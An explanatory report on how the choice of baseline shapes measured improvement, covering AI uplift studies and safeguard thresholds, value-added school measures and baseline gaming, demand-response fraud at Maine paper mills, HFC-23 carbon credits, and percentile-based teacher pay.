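Companies also use uplift to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT came out in 2022, so this baseline excludes modern chatbots. For AI research, the framework instead compares a model's effect with what OpenAI's own researchers could do in 2024.

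The alternative is to compare each new model with whatever people can already use. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a task without AI, and each of four successive models raises the success rate by 20% over the one before.

| | Success rate | Compared with the previous step | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10.0% | – | – |
| First model | 12.0% | 1.20× | 1.20× |
| Second model | 14.4% | 1.20× | 1.44× |
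| Third model | 17.3% | 1.20× | 1.73× |
| Fourth model | 20.7% | 1.20× | 2.07× |

If a company required stronger safeguards at an uplift of 1.5×, the third model would need them under the fixed baseline, but no model would under the moving baseline, even though the success rate has more than doubled.

The small steps are also much harder to detect. A trial would need roughly 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%, but fewer than 200 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20.7%. A company that ran an ordinary-sized trial for each new model could find no significant difference four times in a row.

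A moving baseline is still useful for estimating how much danger a new release adds. If people can already download an equally capable model, releasing another may add little danger, and comparing it with a 2021 baseline would exaggerate its effect. OpenAI's framework partly allows for this. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it must first conclude that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

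OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, uses both a fixed and a moving baseline. Its second tier of biological and chemical risk keeps the 2021 baseline. Its lowest tier covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines, without specifying a date. As search engines add better AI, a model could fit both tiers because it offers little more than today's search but much more than the tools of 2021.

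Fixed baselines become harder to measure over time. Hong and colleagues came fairly close to a 2021 baseline by blocking AI, but their control group could still read web pages and watch videos made since 2021. In a few years, novices who haven't already learned from AI may be hard to find, and METR's trial suggests that some people will refuse to go without it.

An older control group can help if researchers recorded its results well. In a post for METR, a member of Hong's team argues that the trial is valuable partly because it established what novices can do, which experts had disagreed about. But the benchmark is rough. Five of 76 people succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

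OpenAI's fixed date may not last either. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### What practitioners do about it

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Some of these studies gave the control group basic internet search, while others gave it different software or access to human experts. One interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point moves so gradually that people miss a large total change.

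The interviewees wanted researchers to state which tools or ways of working the AI is supposed to replace, and to choose the control group accordingly. They also suggested standard control conditions for common kinds of study. For example, two trials of legal research could give their control groups the same databases and search engine. Standard conditions would make it harder for researchers to pick a control group that produces the result they prefer, and would make results from different years easier to compare.

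Interviewees suggested keeping AI out of the control group with restricted laptops, blocked websites, monitoring, and separate rooms or schedules. Hong and colleagues used several of these measures. Another idea is an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty and the researchers can exclude their data. But those who cheated may have been the ones who were struggling, in which case excluding them would make the control group look stronger.

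Researchers can instead keep everyone in the analysis and adjust for the cheating. In the earlier example, half the control group used AI and the measured uplift was 10 points. Dividing 10 by 1 − q, the share of the control group that did not use AI (0.5), gives the true uplift of 20 points. This works only if the researchers know how many people in the control group used AI and if those people gained as much from it as the AI group did.

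Paying people more for succeeding makes them behave more like someone who badly wants to succeed, but it also gives them more reason to cheat. Paskov and colleagues note that cheating may matter less without such rewards. For its next trials, METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving all developers the same fixed tasks so that they can't withhold the ones they would hate to do without AI. Assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would also stop them from choosing tasks, but even fewer developers might agree to take part.

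Participants' skill at using AI also affects the measured uplift, even if the control group never uses AI. Interviewees suggested measuring this skill, balancing the groups on it, or training everyone first. The right skill level depends on what the study is meant to find out. A trial with beginners shows what people can do with a model today, but a safety decision may depend on what they could do after a few years of practice.

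One interviewee suggested using staged product releases to create control groups. If a company gives a tool to some offices in March and the rest in September, for reasons unrelated to the offices' performance, the offices still waiting can serve as the control group. Nobody has to give up a tool they already use, and researchers don't have to persuade volunteers to work without AI. However, the comparison lasts only until September, and staff in the waiting offices may already be using another company's AI.

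## Value-added measures of schools and teachers

A school has no control group, because the same children can't attend two schools at once. A value-added model instead predicts each pupil's later score from earlier ones and credits the school with the average difference between the actual and predicted scores. England's official progress measure for primary schools works this way, comparing each pupil's result with the national average for pupils who started from a similar point (Tes, *Unexpected progress*).

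Suppose two tests both have a national average of 100, and pupils who start 10 points from the average usually finish 8 points from it. Pupils at school A start at 90 and finish at 95, while pupils at school B start at 110 and finish at 107. The model predicts 92 for A and 108 for B, so A's value-added is +3 and B's is −1, although B's pupils have the higher final score.

Ranking the schools by final score would mostly reward school B for its intake. Harris and Liu (2018), in *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, call this problem "starting gate inequality" and point out that it punishes schools that serve the students most in need. They reviewed US states' plans for judging schools and found that 34 states used value-added or a similar measure. Ten of those states also planned to measure growth toward a fixed standard, which largely brings the inequality back, because the pupils who are off track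 are mostly those who started low.

The baseline is the predicted score, which depends on the first test. If school A had recorded a starting score of 85 for the same pupils, the model would have predicted 88, and the school's value-added score would have been +7.

### Whether earlier scores are a fair baseline

Even with honest scores, the prediction is fair only if earlier scores capture what pupils bring with them. In 2010 the economist Jesse Rothstein tested this in North Carolina by using standard value-added models to estimate fifth-grade teachers' effects on how much their pupils had learned in fourth grade. A teacher can't affect what pupils learned the year before, but the estimated effects were large, probably because schools don't assign pupils to classes at random. If a principal gives one teacher the pupils who had an unusually good fourth-grade year, regression to the mean will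 tend to lower their scores in fifth grade, and the teacher will look worse than she is.

Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff defended value-added in 2014 with a test based on staff changes. When a teacher with high value-added joined a grade, the grade's average score rose by about as much as the model predicted. Rothstein repeated the test in North Carolina and got a similar result, but he also found that pupils' scores from the year before tended to be higher when a better-rated teacher arrived. Some of the rise therefore seemed to come from better-prepared pupils. Chetty and colleagues replied that even an unbiased estimate can be correlated with earlier scores, because it is based on past data.

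This dispute is about which pupils a teacher gets, and doesn't cover schools that have a reason to want the earlier scores to be low. A school that gives the first test itself can make sure its pupils do badly on it. A school can also teach pupils less well this year to keep next year's target low, which is the ratchet effect. The low scores are then accurate, because the pupils have learned less, whereas a school that deliberately lowers scores on the first test falsifies the record without necessarily stopping anyone from learning.

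### A bonus that depended on last year's score

Macartney looked for poorer teaching of this kind in North Carolina. From the 1996–97 school year, the state paid the principal and every teacher at a school $750 each if its pupils' average growth beat a target, and $1,500 each if it also beat a second target set 10% higher. The larger bonus was about 5% of a year's pay for a teacher with 13 years' experience.

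The state set each target from pupils' scores the year before. It expected more growth from pupils who were strong in reading and mathematics combined, but adjusted for regression to the mean when a pupil's score in one subject was unusually high or low. Macartney simplifies this to a target of α times the previous score, so holding back helps only if α is larger than γ, the share of this year's learning that carries over to next year.

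A school's gain from holding back also depends on how long its pupils will stay. A school that ends at grade five can teach its fifth-graders as well as possible without raising its future targets, because those pupils will be at another school the next year. A school that runs to grade eight must meet three more targets with the same pupils.

Suppose α is 0.7, γ is 0.5, and a school values future bonuses as much as present ones. In the year before pupils leave, an extra point of learning raises next year's target by 0.7 and next year's score by 0.5. The school loses 0.2 of a point next year, so the extra point is worth only 0.8. A year earlier, the extra point would be worth 0.7, because half of the extra learning remains in the second year and the school would lose a further 0.1 then. In the simplest version of Macartney's model, effort falls in the same proportion. The table shows each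 school's effort as a percentage of what it would be without future targets.

| Grade | School ending at grade 5 | School ending at grade 8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 61.25 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 80 | 62.5 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 65 | 35 |

The model predicts that schools ending at grade five will do better in every grade the two kinds of school share, with the largest lead in grade five.

### Three subtractions

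Comparing grade-five scores alone wouldn't test this prediction, because the two kinds of school differ in other ways. Before the bonus began, 94% of the schools running to grade eight were in small towns or rural areas, compared with 46% of those ending at grade five. Macartney therefore used a triple-difference design.

He first subtracted each group's average score before the bonus from its average afterwards, which removes lasting differences between the schools. He then subtracted the rise at schools running to grade eight from the rise at schools ending at grade five, which removes changes that affected both. Finally, he subtracted the same difference calculated for grade four, which removes any trend that affected one kind of school equally in both grades. These are the results, in points on the state's test scale, after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, school location and teachers'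 licensing scores.

| | Rise, schools ending at grade 5 | Rise, schools ending at grade 8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | 8.77 | 7.31 | 1.46 |
| Grade 4 | 7.52 | 7.05 | 0.47 |
| Grade 5 minus grade 4 | 1.25 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

The final difference of 0.99 points is 5.9% of a standard deviation in grade-five scores. Without the adjustments it is 0.80 points, or 4.7%. For comparison, Macartney cites estimates that teachers account for 8 to 15% of a standard deviation in test scores.

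Scores rose substantially at both kinds of school, so holding back seems to have reduced the improvement without making pupils worse off than before the bonus. The estimate may understate the effect, because the last subtraction removes any gap that holding back had already created in grade four.

The result held up in several checks. Among schools that kept the same grades throughout the study, the difference was larger, at 1.43 to 1.66 points. Macartney also found a difference when he compared only rural schools. When he pretended that the bonus had started in a different year, the estimate was smaller, although it was still about 1 point for the years just before and after the real starting year.

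Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The sample had only 97 schools running to grade eight, compared with 849 ending at grade five. Under the model, the gap should also widen between grades three and four, but the data don't clearly show that. Macartney also compared schools ending at grade five with schools ending at grade six. He found a difference of 3.9 to 5.6% of a standard deviation after adjustments, but it was no longer statistically significant among schools that had kept the same grades.

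### Effort, or better teachers in the last grade

A principal could produce much the same pattern without anyone holding back, by moving the best teachers to the last grade. Some principals seem to have done this. Among teachers with up to 12 years' experience who changed grade in 1998, the better half moved up by 0.27 of a grade relative to the weaker half. Macartney found no clear difference when more experienced teachers were included.

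To find out how much this mattered, Macartney separated teachers who had changed grade since the bonus began from those who hadn't. The total effect in this analysis was 1.41 points, with 0.71 from teachers who had stayed in the same grade and 0.70 from those who had moved. Teachers who stayed could contribute only by changing their effort, while those who moved could contribute through both effort and their new assignment, so he concludes that effort explains more than half of the effect. But the margin of error on each figure is about as large as the figure itself, so the exact split is uncertain.

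### What a lower target would cost

Macartney proposes lowering α until it equals γ. An extra point of learning would then raise next year's target and next year's score by the same amount, so the school would lose nothing by teaching well. In the example above, lowering α from 0.7 to 0.5 would bring effort in every grade up to 100%.

The drawback is that the target becomes easier to meet. North Carolina's bonus had only two steps, so a school that was sure to beat both targets had little financial reason to try harder. A lower α also corrects less for pupils' starting points, so schools with strong intakes get the easiest targets and some of the starting gate inequality returns.

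This drawback could be very large if the effects of effort fade quickly. Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic (2018), in *Teacher Performance and Accountability Incentives*, estimated how long teachers' effects on test scores last. About 40% of the effect of a teacher's lasting ability remained after a year, but only 10% of the effect of extra effort did. They think this is partly because teachers were teaching to the test. If 10% is typical, α would have to fall to about 0.1 to remove the incentive to hold back, and the target would then hardly depend on pupils' earlier scores. However, they measured effort under a different scheme, the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which imposed sanctions on schools where too few pupils reached a fixed pass mark. Macartney's own model assumes that the effects of effort last as long as other learning.

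Even if teachers hold back some effort, value-added targets may be better than fixed ones. *Incentive Design in Education* (Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic, 2015) estimated in a simulation that North Carolina's value-added target raised average scores by 75% more than the state's fixed target did, but also left pupils' scores 20% more spread out.

### A September test that barely moved

Schools in North Carolina may also have neglected the first test. The state gives its "grade two" test in September of grade three and uses the result as the earlier score for the grade-three target. Schools get no bonus for good results on this test. After the bonus began, average scores on it hardly changed, while those in grades three to five rose by about 7 to 9 points at schools ending at grade five.

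Macartney reads this as a sign that schools put as little effort as possible into grade two. The same result could come from pupils or teachers not taking the September test seriously. Scores would also stay flat, without anyone holding back, if schools taught grade two as before and put their extra effort into the grades that earned a bonus.

### Marking seven-year-olds down

More direct evidence of low baselines comes from England, where primary schools' progress scores used to start from an assessment at age seven. FFT Education Datalab's *We worry about teachers inflating results* (2015) compares infant schools with all-through primary schools. Infant schools, whose pupils leave at seven, benefited from high marks because the assessment was their final result. All-through primaries, which keep pupils until eleven, benefited from low marks because the assessment was the baseline for their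 later progress scores.

Until 2003, external markers graded these tests, and infant schools' scores were only slightly higher than primary schools'. After schools took over the assessment, the gap grew much larger. Datalab, a group that analyses English school data, found little evidence that infant schools had inflated their marks and concluded that primary schools had lowered theirs. The difference was greatest for high-attaining children.

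Datalab also looked at infant schools that became all-through primaries. Their pupils had appeared to make unusually good progress between five and seven, but this advantage faded after the change. Between five and eleven, pupils at separate infant and junior schools made about as much progress as those at all-through primaries. It therefore seems unlikely that infant schools were especially good and junior schools especially bad.

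This needn't have involved deliberate cheating. Judging a young child's work is subjective, and a teacher who gains from a low mark may not give the child the benefit of the doubt. Datalab also suggests that teachers in a school with older pupils may have a stricter idea of what a high level means. The timing can't rule this out, because teachers' standards could affect the marks only once teachers did the assessing. In either case, the baseline at primary schools was too low, which made their later progress look too good.

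The progress measure put junior schools, which take children from seven to eleven, at a disadvantage. It compared their pupils with children across the country who had the same recorded score at seven. Many of those children were at primary schools that had marked them strictly, so they probably knew more than their scores suggested. A junior school could teach just as well as a primary school, and its pupils would still appear to make less progress.

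A later Datalab analysis of 100,000 pupils at 2,400 schools controlled for the children's test scores. Tes reported that infant schools were more likely than all-through primaries to judge a child with the same test score as working at greater depth than the expected standard. This makes it unlikely that abler pupils at infant schools fully explain the gap, but it doesn't show which schools' judgements were wrong.

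### Targets and pretests in American classrooms

Many American teachers work in subjects or grades without a statewide test, so a value-added model can't score them. Some states and districts instead use student learning objectives, which are targets a teacher sets for pupils at the start of the year. By 2015 about 30 states recommended or required them, according to *Making a Tough Choice* (Atteberry and LaCour, 2021). If the target depends on a pretest that the teacher writes, gives and marks, the teacher can lower the baseline by making the pretest hard or marking it strictly. Most states limit this. In a review the paper cites, the teacher didn't choose the test in 26 of 30 states.

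A teacher can also set a low target. Atteberry and LaCour studied a southeastern district where teachers looked at each pupil's scores from the previous spring and chose a target for that pupil by mid-November. The principal then reviewed the targets. A teacher earned a bonus of $2,500 to $5,000 if at least half of the pupils met their targets, and the bonus was larger if more of them did.

Pupils missed about 40% of the targets, so teachers were not setting them as low as they could. But this is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because a teacher whose pupils met 60% of their targets would still get a bonus. The study also can't show whether teachers lower their own pretests, because the starting scores came from the previous spring and the district used the same tests for every class in a grade.

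Testing early also lowers a pretest score, as it does with England's reception baseline. NWEA, which makes the widely used MAP Growth tests, gives an example in *Getting precise*. One school tests its pupils in weeks 2 and 34 of the school year, and another tests in weeks 6 and 30. The first has 32 weeks between tests and the second has 24, so if pupils learn at the same steady rate, the first will show a third more growth. Software that treats both schools as having tested in the same weeks will overrate the first and underrate the second.

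Pupils may also try less hard on the autumn test, or have less time. Suppose a pupil would get 24 of 40 four-option questions right but guesses the last ten. She can expect to get about 20.5 right, a score about 9 percentage points lower. If she takes the spring test seriously, those 9 points will count as growth.

Test times alone can't show how often this happens. NWEA's *Testing duration* reports that in 2022–23 most tests took 40 to 55 minutes and that the longest average was 58 minutes, for fifth-graders in spring. A longer spring test could mean that pupils rushed in autumn or that they got harder questions in spring, since MAP Growth adjusts its difficulty to the pupil.

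### England's baseline on entry

England is replacing the age-seven baseline with the reception baseline. This largely prevents schools from lowering the baseline by teaching less well, because they have taught the children for at most six weeks before the test, except for any who attended the school's own nursery. A school could still lower the baseline by giving the test badly or marking it too strictly.

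According to the government's statutory guidance, *2026 reception baseline assessment* (2026), schools receive only short written statements about how each child did, not numerical scores, and the Department for Education uses the data only to calculate progress measures. Withholding the scores makes it harder for a school to work out how much progress each child needs to make. But staff mark part of the assessment, so they can still lower a score without seeing the total.

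Headteachers must declare that their school followed the rules or reported any problems. The department plans no monitoring visits in 2026–27, but it reviews the data and may question a school about, for example, an assessment completed outside school hours. If it finds that a school broke the rules in a way that affected pupils' results, it leaves those pupils out of the progress measure, so the school doesn't benefit from falsely low scores.

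The first progress scores are due in summer 2028, for the children who started school in 2021–22. They will cover only all-through primary schools, according to the government's overview, *Reception baseline assessment*. This avoids judging junior schools from a baseline set by another school, but leaves them without this measure.

The seven-year wait probably weakens the incentive to lower the baseline, because the teachers and headteacher who benefit may not be the ones who gave the assessment. A test at four is also likely to predict results at eleven less well than a test at seven would, so each point taken off the baseline should add less to the progress score. The disadvantage, as with Macartney's lower α, is that a weaker prediction corrects for less of the difference between schools' intakes.

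An earlier baseline also changes which schools do well, even if every score is honest. FFT Education Datalab's *How could Key Stage 2 progress measures be calculated in 2024* (2023) examines what would happen if progress were measured from teachers' assessments at age five. Junior schools' results would move closer to those of all-through primaries, but special schools would do much worse, as would schools with many disadvantaged pupils and few who speak English as an additional language. This is probably because children who are still learning English get low scores at five and then catch up quickly, and their school gets credit for good teaching. The reception baseline is also in English, so it may have the same effect.

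The reception baseline could still change before 2028. In September 2026, more than 130 people from the education sector asked for a review of it, as Tes' *Early years experts demand ‘urgent review’ of RBA* (2026) reports. They wrote to Lucy Powell, now education secretary, who had earlier warned that schools would want children to do badly on such a test. They objected to the amount of screen time, not to this incentive for schools. On November 30, the government announced a major overhaul of how it holds schools to account, according to Tes' *How schools will be measured under DfE reforms* (2026). It will also consult on adding some statutory tests and removing others, as Tes' *Revealed* (2026) reports.

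## Fixes that take the baseline out of the measured party's hands

Schools still partly control England's reception baseline. A baseline that the measured party can't influence would be safer. An evaluator could take it from records that predate the scheme, let an outside body set it, or compare the party with similar ones. Grid operators, carbon markets and schools have tried versions of these designs with money at stake.

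Electricity and carbon schemes pay for reductions, so a party can gain by using more power or polluting more at the start to inflate its baseline.

### Two paper mills in Maine

In demand response, a grid operator pays customers to draw less electricity than usual when power is scarce. In 2007, the operator ISO New England set each customer's baseline as its average daytime use over its first five business days in the scheme. The operator counted only power from the grid, so a factory with its own generator could raise its baseline by turning the generator down on those days.

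Rumford Paper's mill used about 95 megawatts and normally generated nearly all of it. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), a settlement with the US energy regulator, describes how the mill cut its generation by 30 to 40 megawatts during the five days used to set its baseline, paying $120,000 for replacement power. When the mill went back to normal, ISO New England treated the difference as a reduction and paid Rumford $2.84 million in just over six months, though no reduction had happened.

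Lincoln Paper and Tissue did the same on a smaller scale, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016). On each of the five days, it turned its generator down by 3 megawatts shortly before 7 a.m. and back up just after 6 p.m. The extra power cost about $10,000, and Lincoln received $379,016.

Five unusual days mattered for six months, even though the baseline was a rolling average, because ISO New England left out any day on which it had accepted a customer's offer to cut its use. Such a rule is useful because it prevents the ratchet effect, in which a customer that really cuts its use lowers its own baseline, but here it preserved a false baseline. The mills offered reductions on almost every working day at the minimum price, $50 per megawatt-hour in Lincoln's case. Market prices were usually higher, so ISO New England accepted nearly every offer and the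 baselines hardly changed. In February 2008 the minimum rose to $121, and ISO New England stopped accepting Lincoln's offers.

Both companies admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. Rumford's managers had repeatedly asked their consultants whether the plan was legitimate, and the consultants said it was. FERC assessed a $7.5 million penalty against the consulting firm, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013). Rumford's penalty was $10 million on top of repaying the money, but the company was bankrupt, and FERC settled for $200,000 more than Rumford had received.

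### Control households and self-reported baselines

A grid operator can run a randomized trial instead of using each customer's past consumption as the baseline. Suppose 2,000 households sign up, and on a hot afternoon the operator asks a random 1,000 of them to cut back. If those households use 2.4 kilowatt-hours on average and the others use 3.0, the request saved about 0.6 kilowatt-hours per household. Nobody can increase that figure by using more electricity the week before.

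A control group measures the total saving well, but it is an awkward basis for payment because it doesn't show how much each household saved. If the operator pays each household for using less than the control average, a family away on holiday gets paid even though it did nothing to save power. If the operator splits the payment equally among 1,000 households, a household that saves one more kilowatt-hour is paid for only a thousandth of it. The control households may also cut back if they hear a public appeal to save power, which makes the measured saving too small. And a large factory, such as a paper mill in Maine, may have too few similar factories to compare it with.

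Another option is to let customers state their own baselines and penalize them for being wrong. Suppose the operator pays $100 for each megawatt-hour below the stated baseline and calls for reductions on one day in ten, chosen at random. On the other days, it charges $12 for each megawatt-hour of difference between actual use and the stated baseline. Overstating the baseline by one megawatt-hour a day earns a customer an average of $10 a day but costs an average of $10.80 in penalties, so the customer loses money.

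The penalty stops working if the operator calls too often. With calls on nine days in ten, the same lie gains the customer $90 a day, and the penalty would have to exceed $900 to deter it. Even a penalty that large would fail, because the customer could avoid it by wasting a megawatt-hour on the one day without a call, for perhaps $60. A scheme like the one the mills joined, which accepted offers almost every working day, would leave too few ordinary days to check the baseline.

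### Records that closed too late

A baseline from before the scheme is safe only if nobody knew the scheme was coming when the record was made. The software company whose developers had to double their output met this condition, but the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which lets projects in developing countries sell credits for cutting emissions, did not quite meet it.

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, usually 1.5 to 4 tonnes for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant. The scheme gave 11,700 credits for each tonne of HFC-23 destroyed, because it counted that tonne as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A plant that made 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year with 3% waste could earn 3.5 million credits a year. If it cut its waste to 1.5%, it would earn half as many.

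The CDM therefore limited the credits using each plant's own history from 2000 to 2004. It credited refrigerant production only up to the plant's highest annual output in that period, and waste only up to its lowest annual rate or 3%, whichever was lower. The waste limit was harder to game, because a plant would have had to inflate its waste rate in every year to raise it, but could raise the production limit by inflating output in just one.

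Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) point out in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* that the program was first announced in 2003, while the record was still open. They cite earlier evidence that plants increased their HFC-23 before it closed. In their middle projection, the 12 plants they studied received credits for 14% more gas than they would have with undistorted baselines, though that figure also includes any honest growth the projection missed. They advise against announcing a scheme while participants can still manipulate the baseline.

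That advice is hard to follow more than once. After one scheme has rewarded high past emissions, companies may keep their emissions high in case another scheme follows. The method also needs old records kept for another purpose, and these may not exist. ISO New England, for example, had hourly data for a customer only from when the customer joined.

### How a frozen baseline goes stale

Even a baseline taken from honest records becomes less accurate over time. The CDM could apply the 2000–2004 figures for up to 21 years, during which plants might grow or become cleaner. The plant that made 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant with 3% waste has a frozen baseline of 300 tonnes of HFC-23. If it would have grown to 15,000 tonnes anyway with the same waste rate, its true baseline is 450 tonnes and it gets too few credits. It gets too many if it would have cut its waste to 2% without growing, because its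 true baseline is then 200 tonnes.

Munnings and colleagues estimate that these errors roughly cancelled. In their middle projection, plants received credits for 5,926 tonnes of reductions that weren't real and no credit for 5,941 tonnes that were. But the result depends on what the plants would have done without the scheme, which nobody can observe. Under their lowest projection, the scheme credited a net 7,977 tonnes too many, and under their highest, 34,000 tonnes too few. The scheme issued credits for 41,527 tonnes.

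OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological risk is frozen in the same way. Updating such a baseline keeps it realistic but gives the measured party another chance to influence it. The rolling average would have given the mills that chance if ISO New England had included every day in it.

### When a limit becomes a target

The CDM's limit on waste gave plants no reason to exceed it, but still rewarded them for producing more waste up to the limit. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a campaign group's request for stricter rules, compares 17 plants with their limits and lists 11 that ran exactly at their limit or just above it, although most plants' waste rates had varied much more in 2000–2004.

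Two plants also produced waste at a much lower rate during periods when they couldn't earn credits because they had reached their production limits. One plant's rate fell to 1.1%, compared with 1.64% in its lowest year before the scheme. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 “Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams”* confirms the 1.1% figure and adds that the plant was making a typical amount of refrigerant at the time. The panel notes that waste rates also vary with the catalyst and operating conditions, so two plants alone wouldn't prove much, but the cluster of plants at their limits is harder to explain by chance.

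Two Russian sites provide a test of what happens without a limit. They earned credits under Joint Implementation, a scheme similar to the CDM for countries with their own emissions targets. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports Schneider and Kollmuss's analysis of four plants there, which produced HFC-23 or another potent greenhouse gas, SF6. In 2008 and 2009, two projects calculated their credits with the CDM's limits. In June 2011 they dropped the limits, backdating the change to January 2010.

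Waste gas rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011 to levels the plants had never reached. Most of the increase came from generating more waste per unit of the main product, not from making more of the product. Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that the four plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66% to 79% of all the credits they earned without limits. The timing makes this stronger evidence of gaming than the clustering at CDM plants, and suggests that even an imperfect limit had prevented a lot of it.

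Outside auditors didn't prevent it. In their original documents, the projects reported that their sites had destroyed some HFC-23 before joining, which should have reduced their credits. In 2011 they declared this inaccurate and said the sites had destroyed none. A different auditing firm confirmed each version.

### A standard that no plant can influence

The CDM Executive Board's *CDM EB 65 Press Highlights* (2011) announced a stricter method for HFC-23 that November. According to Munnings and colleagues, the method set the credited waste rate at 1%. Plants can't get below about 1% without equipment to burn the gas, so every plant would exceed the limit and none could earn more by running less cleanly. A limit removes the incentive to pollute more only if it is no higher than the polluter's rate would have been without the scheme.

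Plants could still earn credits by making more refrigerant, up to their production limits. The panel had found that twelve plants stopped production when they reached those limits, which suggests that credits partly determined how much they made. *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, another campaign group, also makes this criticism, and adds that the new method cut credits by two-thirds but didn't apply to crediting periods already under way. When the board announced the method, the European Union had already decided to bar companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013, so there was little time to see how plants would respond to the 1% limit.

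Strict standards give some real reductions no credit, so participants may decide joining isn't worthwhile. HFC-23 plants could afford a strict standard. With credits based on 1% waste, a plant making 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant would still earn 1.17 million credits a year, worth €11.7 million before tax at €10 each, while the equipment cost about $13.6 million to install and little to run. Munnings and colleagues warn that projects with higher costs might drop out.

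A common standard also ignores where each party started, which measuring improvement was meant to account for. This matters less for computer programs, where a hardware limit is the same for everyone, than for schools that admit very different students.

### Ranking pupils who start level

*Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2011) proposes a bonus for teachers that accounts for differences in the pupils they start with, without setting a growth target. At the start of the year, the school authority groups each pupil with all the others in the system who have the same starting score and similar classmates. At the end of the year, it ranks each pupil within that group. A pupil who does at least as well as 70% of the group gets a percentile score of 0.7. The teacher's bonus is proportional to the sum of her pupils' percentile scores.

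In their basic model, a pupil's final skill is

g(a) + t + αe + ε,

where a is the pupil's starting skill, g(a) is what the pupil would know without any teaching this year, t is the teacher's effort with the whole class, e is her effort with this pupil, α is how much that individual effort achieves, and ε is luck. Two pupils in the same group have the same g(a), so it cancels when the authority compares them. Only teaching and luck decide who ranks higher. The shared first turn in chart training works in a similar way, because revisions of the same first answer all start level.

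The standard is whatever other teachers achieve with similar pupils that year, so a teacher who does very well doesn't face a higher target the next year as a result. Because the authority needs only the ranking, it can also use a completely new test each time, which makes it harder to coach pupils for particular questions. But ranks can't show whether pupils as a whole are learning more than they used to. Barlevy and Neal suggest measuring that with a separate test whose results don't affect teachers' pay.

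### Whether a low starting score still pays

At least in the basic model, a teacher can't gain next year by actually teaching less this year. Her pupils would start next year in a lower group, compared with others who know as little as they do, and would still have an even chance of outscoring each of them.

This protection may weaken if the effects of extra effort fade quickly, as Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic's estimates suggest. Pupils who scored well because their teacher worked unusually hard could then fall behind rivals who had the same scores but whose learning lasted longer. A school that keeps its pupils for several years, and is paid for their ranks each year, might again gain by holding back effort.

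Faking a low score pays under this scheme, because it puts the pupil in a group whose g(a) is lower than her own. Suppose pupils' gains follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 10. A pupil who really starts at 50 should beat half of her group. If her teacher gets her starting score recorded as 40, she should beat 76% of her new group, and if it is recorded as 30, 92%. A percentile can't go above 100, so the profit from cheating is limited but not removed, whereas payment for the raw gain would keep rising with every point taken off the baseline.

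Barlevy and Neal acknowledge that their scheme does nothing about outright cheating, so it needs a starting test that the teacher doesn't control. Last year's final test can work well if the pupils had a different teacher then, because that teacher wanted them to score high. It works less well if one teacher keeps the class for two years, although lowering the first year's scores would reduce her bonus for that year.

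If every teacher lowered every starting score by 10 points, the groups would stay the same and nobody would gain. But if one teacher stayed honest, her pupil with a true score of 50 would be compared with pupils who could have scored 60, and would beat only 24% of them. Ranking can therefore pressure honest teachers to cheat once others do.

### Collusion and contaminated comparisons

Teachers could also agree to work less. If only two teachers compete and both ease off, each still wins about half the contests and earns the same bonus. Barlevy and Neal therefore prefer large contests in which teachers don't know whom they are competing against. Teachers would then find it hard to arrange a deal, and one teacher's effort would barely change the standard for everyone else.

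A comparison group can also become useless if too many of its members join the scheme. According to Munnings and colleagues, every eligible HFC-23 plant took part in the CDM, so there were no similar plants outside it from which to estimate what would have happened without credits. Newer plants were ineligible, but the CDM's panel thought they probably had lower waste rates, so they would have been a poor match.

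### Trials in China and Tanzania

Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2019) tested the percentile scheme in 216 schools in western China, in *Pay by Design*. The sample included 8,892 pupils and their sixth-grade mathematics teachers in poor rural counties, according to *Teaching to the Tails*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Schools were randomly assigned to groups in which teachers got either no bonus or a bonus based on their pupils' final scores, their gains over the year, or their percentile ranks among pupils with similar starting scores.

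Pupils did better under the percentile bonus than under either of the simpler ones, and Loyalka and colleagues found that the benefits were spread broadly within each class. This is good evidence that the scheme can improve teaching, but the trial compared what pupils learned and did not test whether teachers lower starting scores. The percentile bonus may have done better simply because it rewarded every pupil's progress, while the other bonuses depended on class averages.

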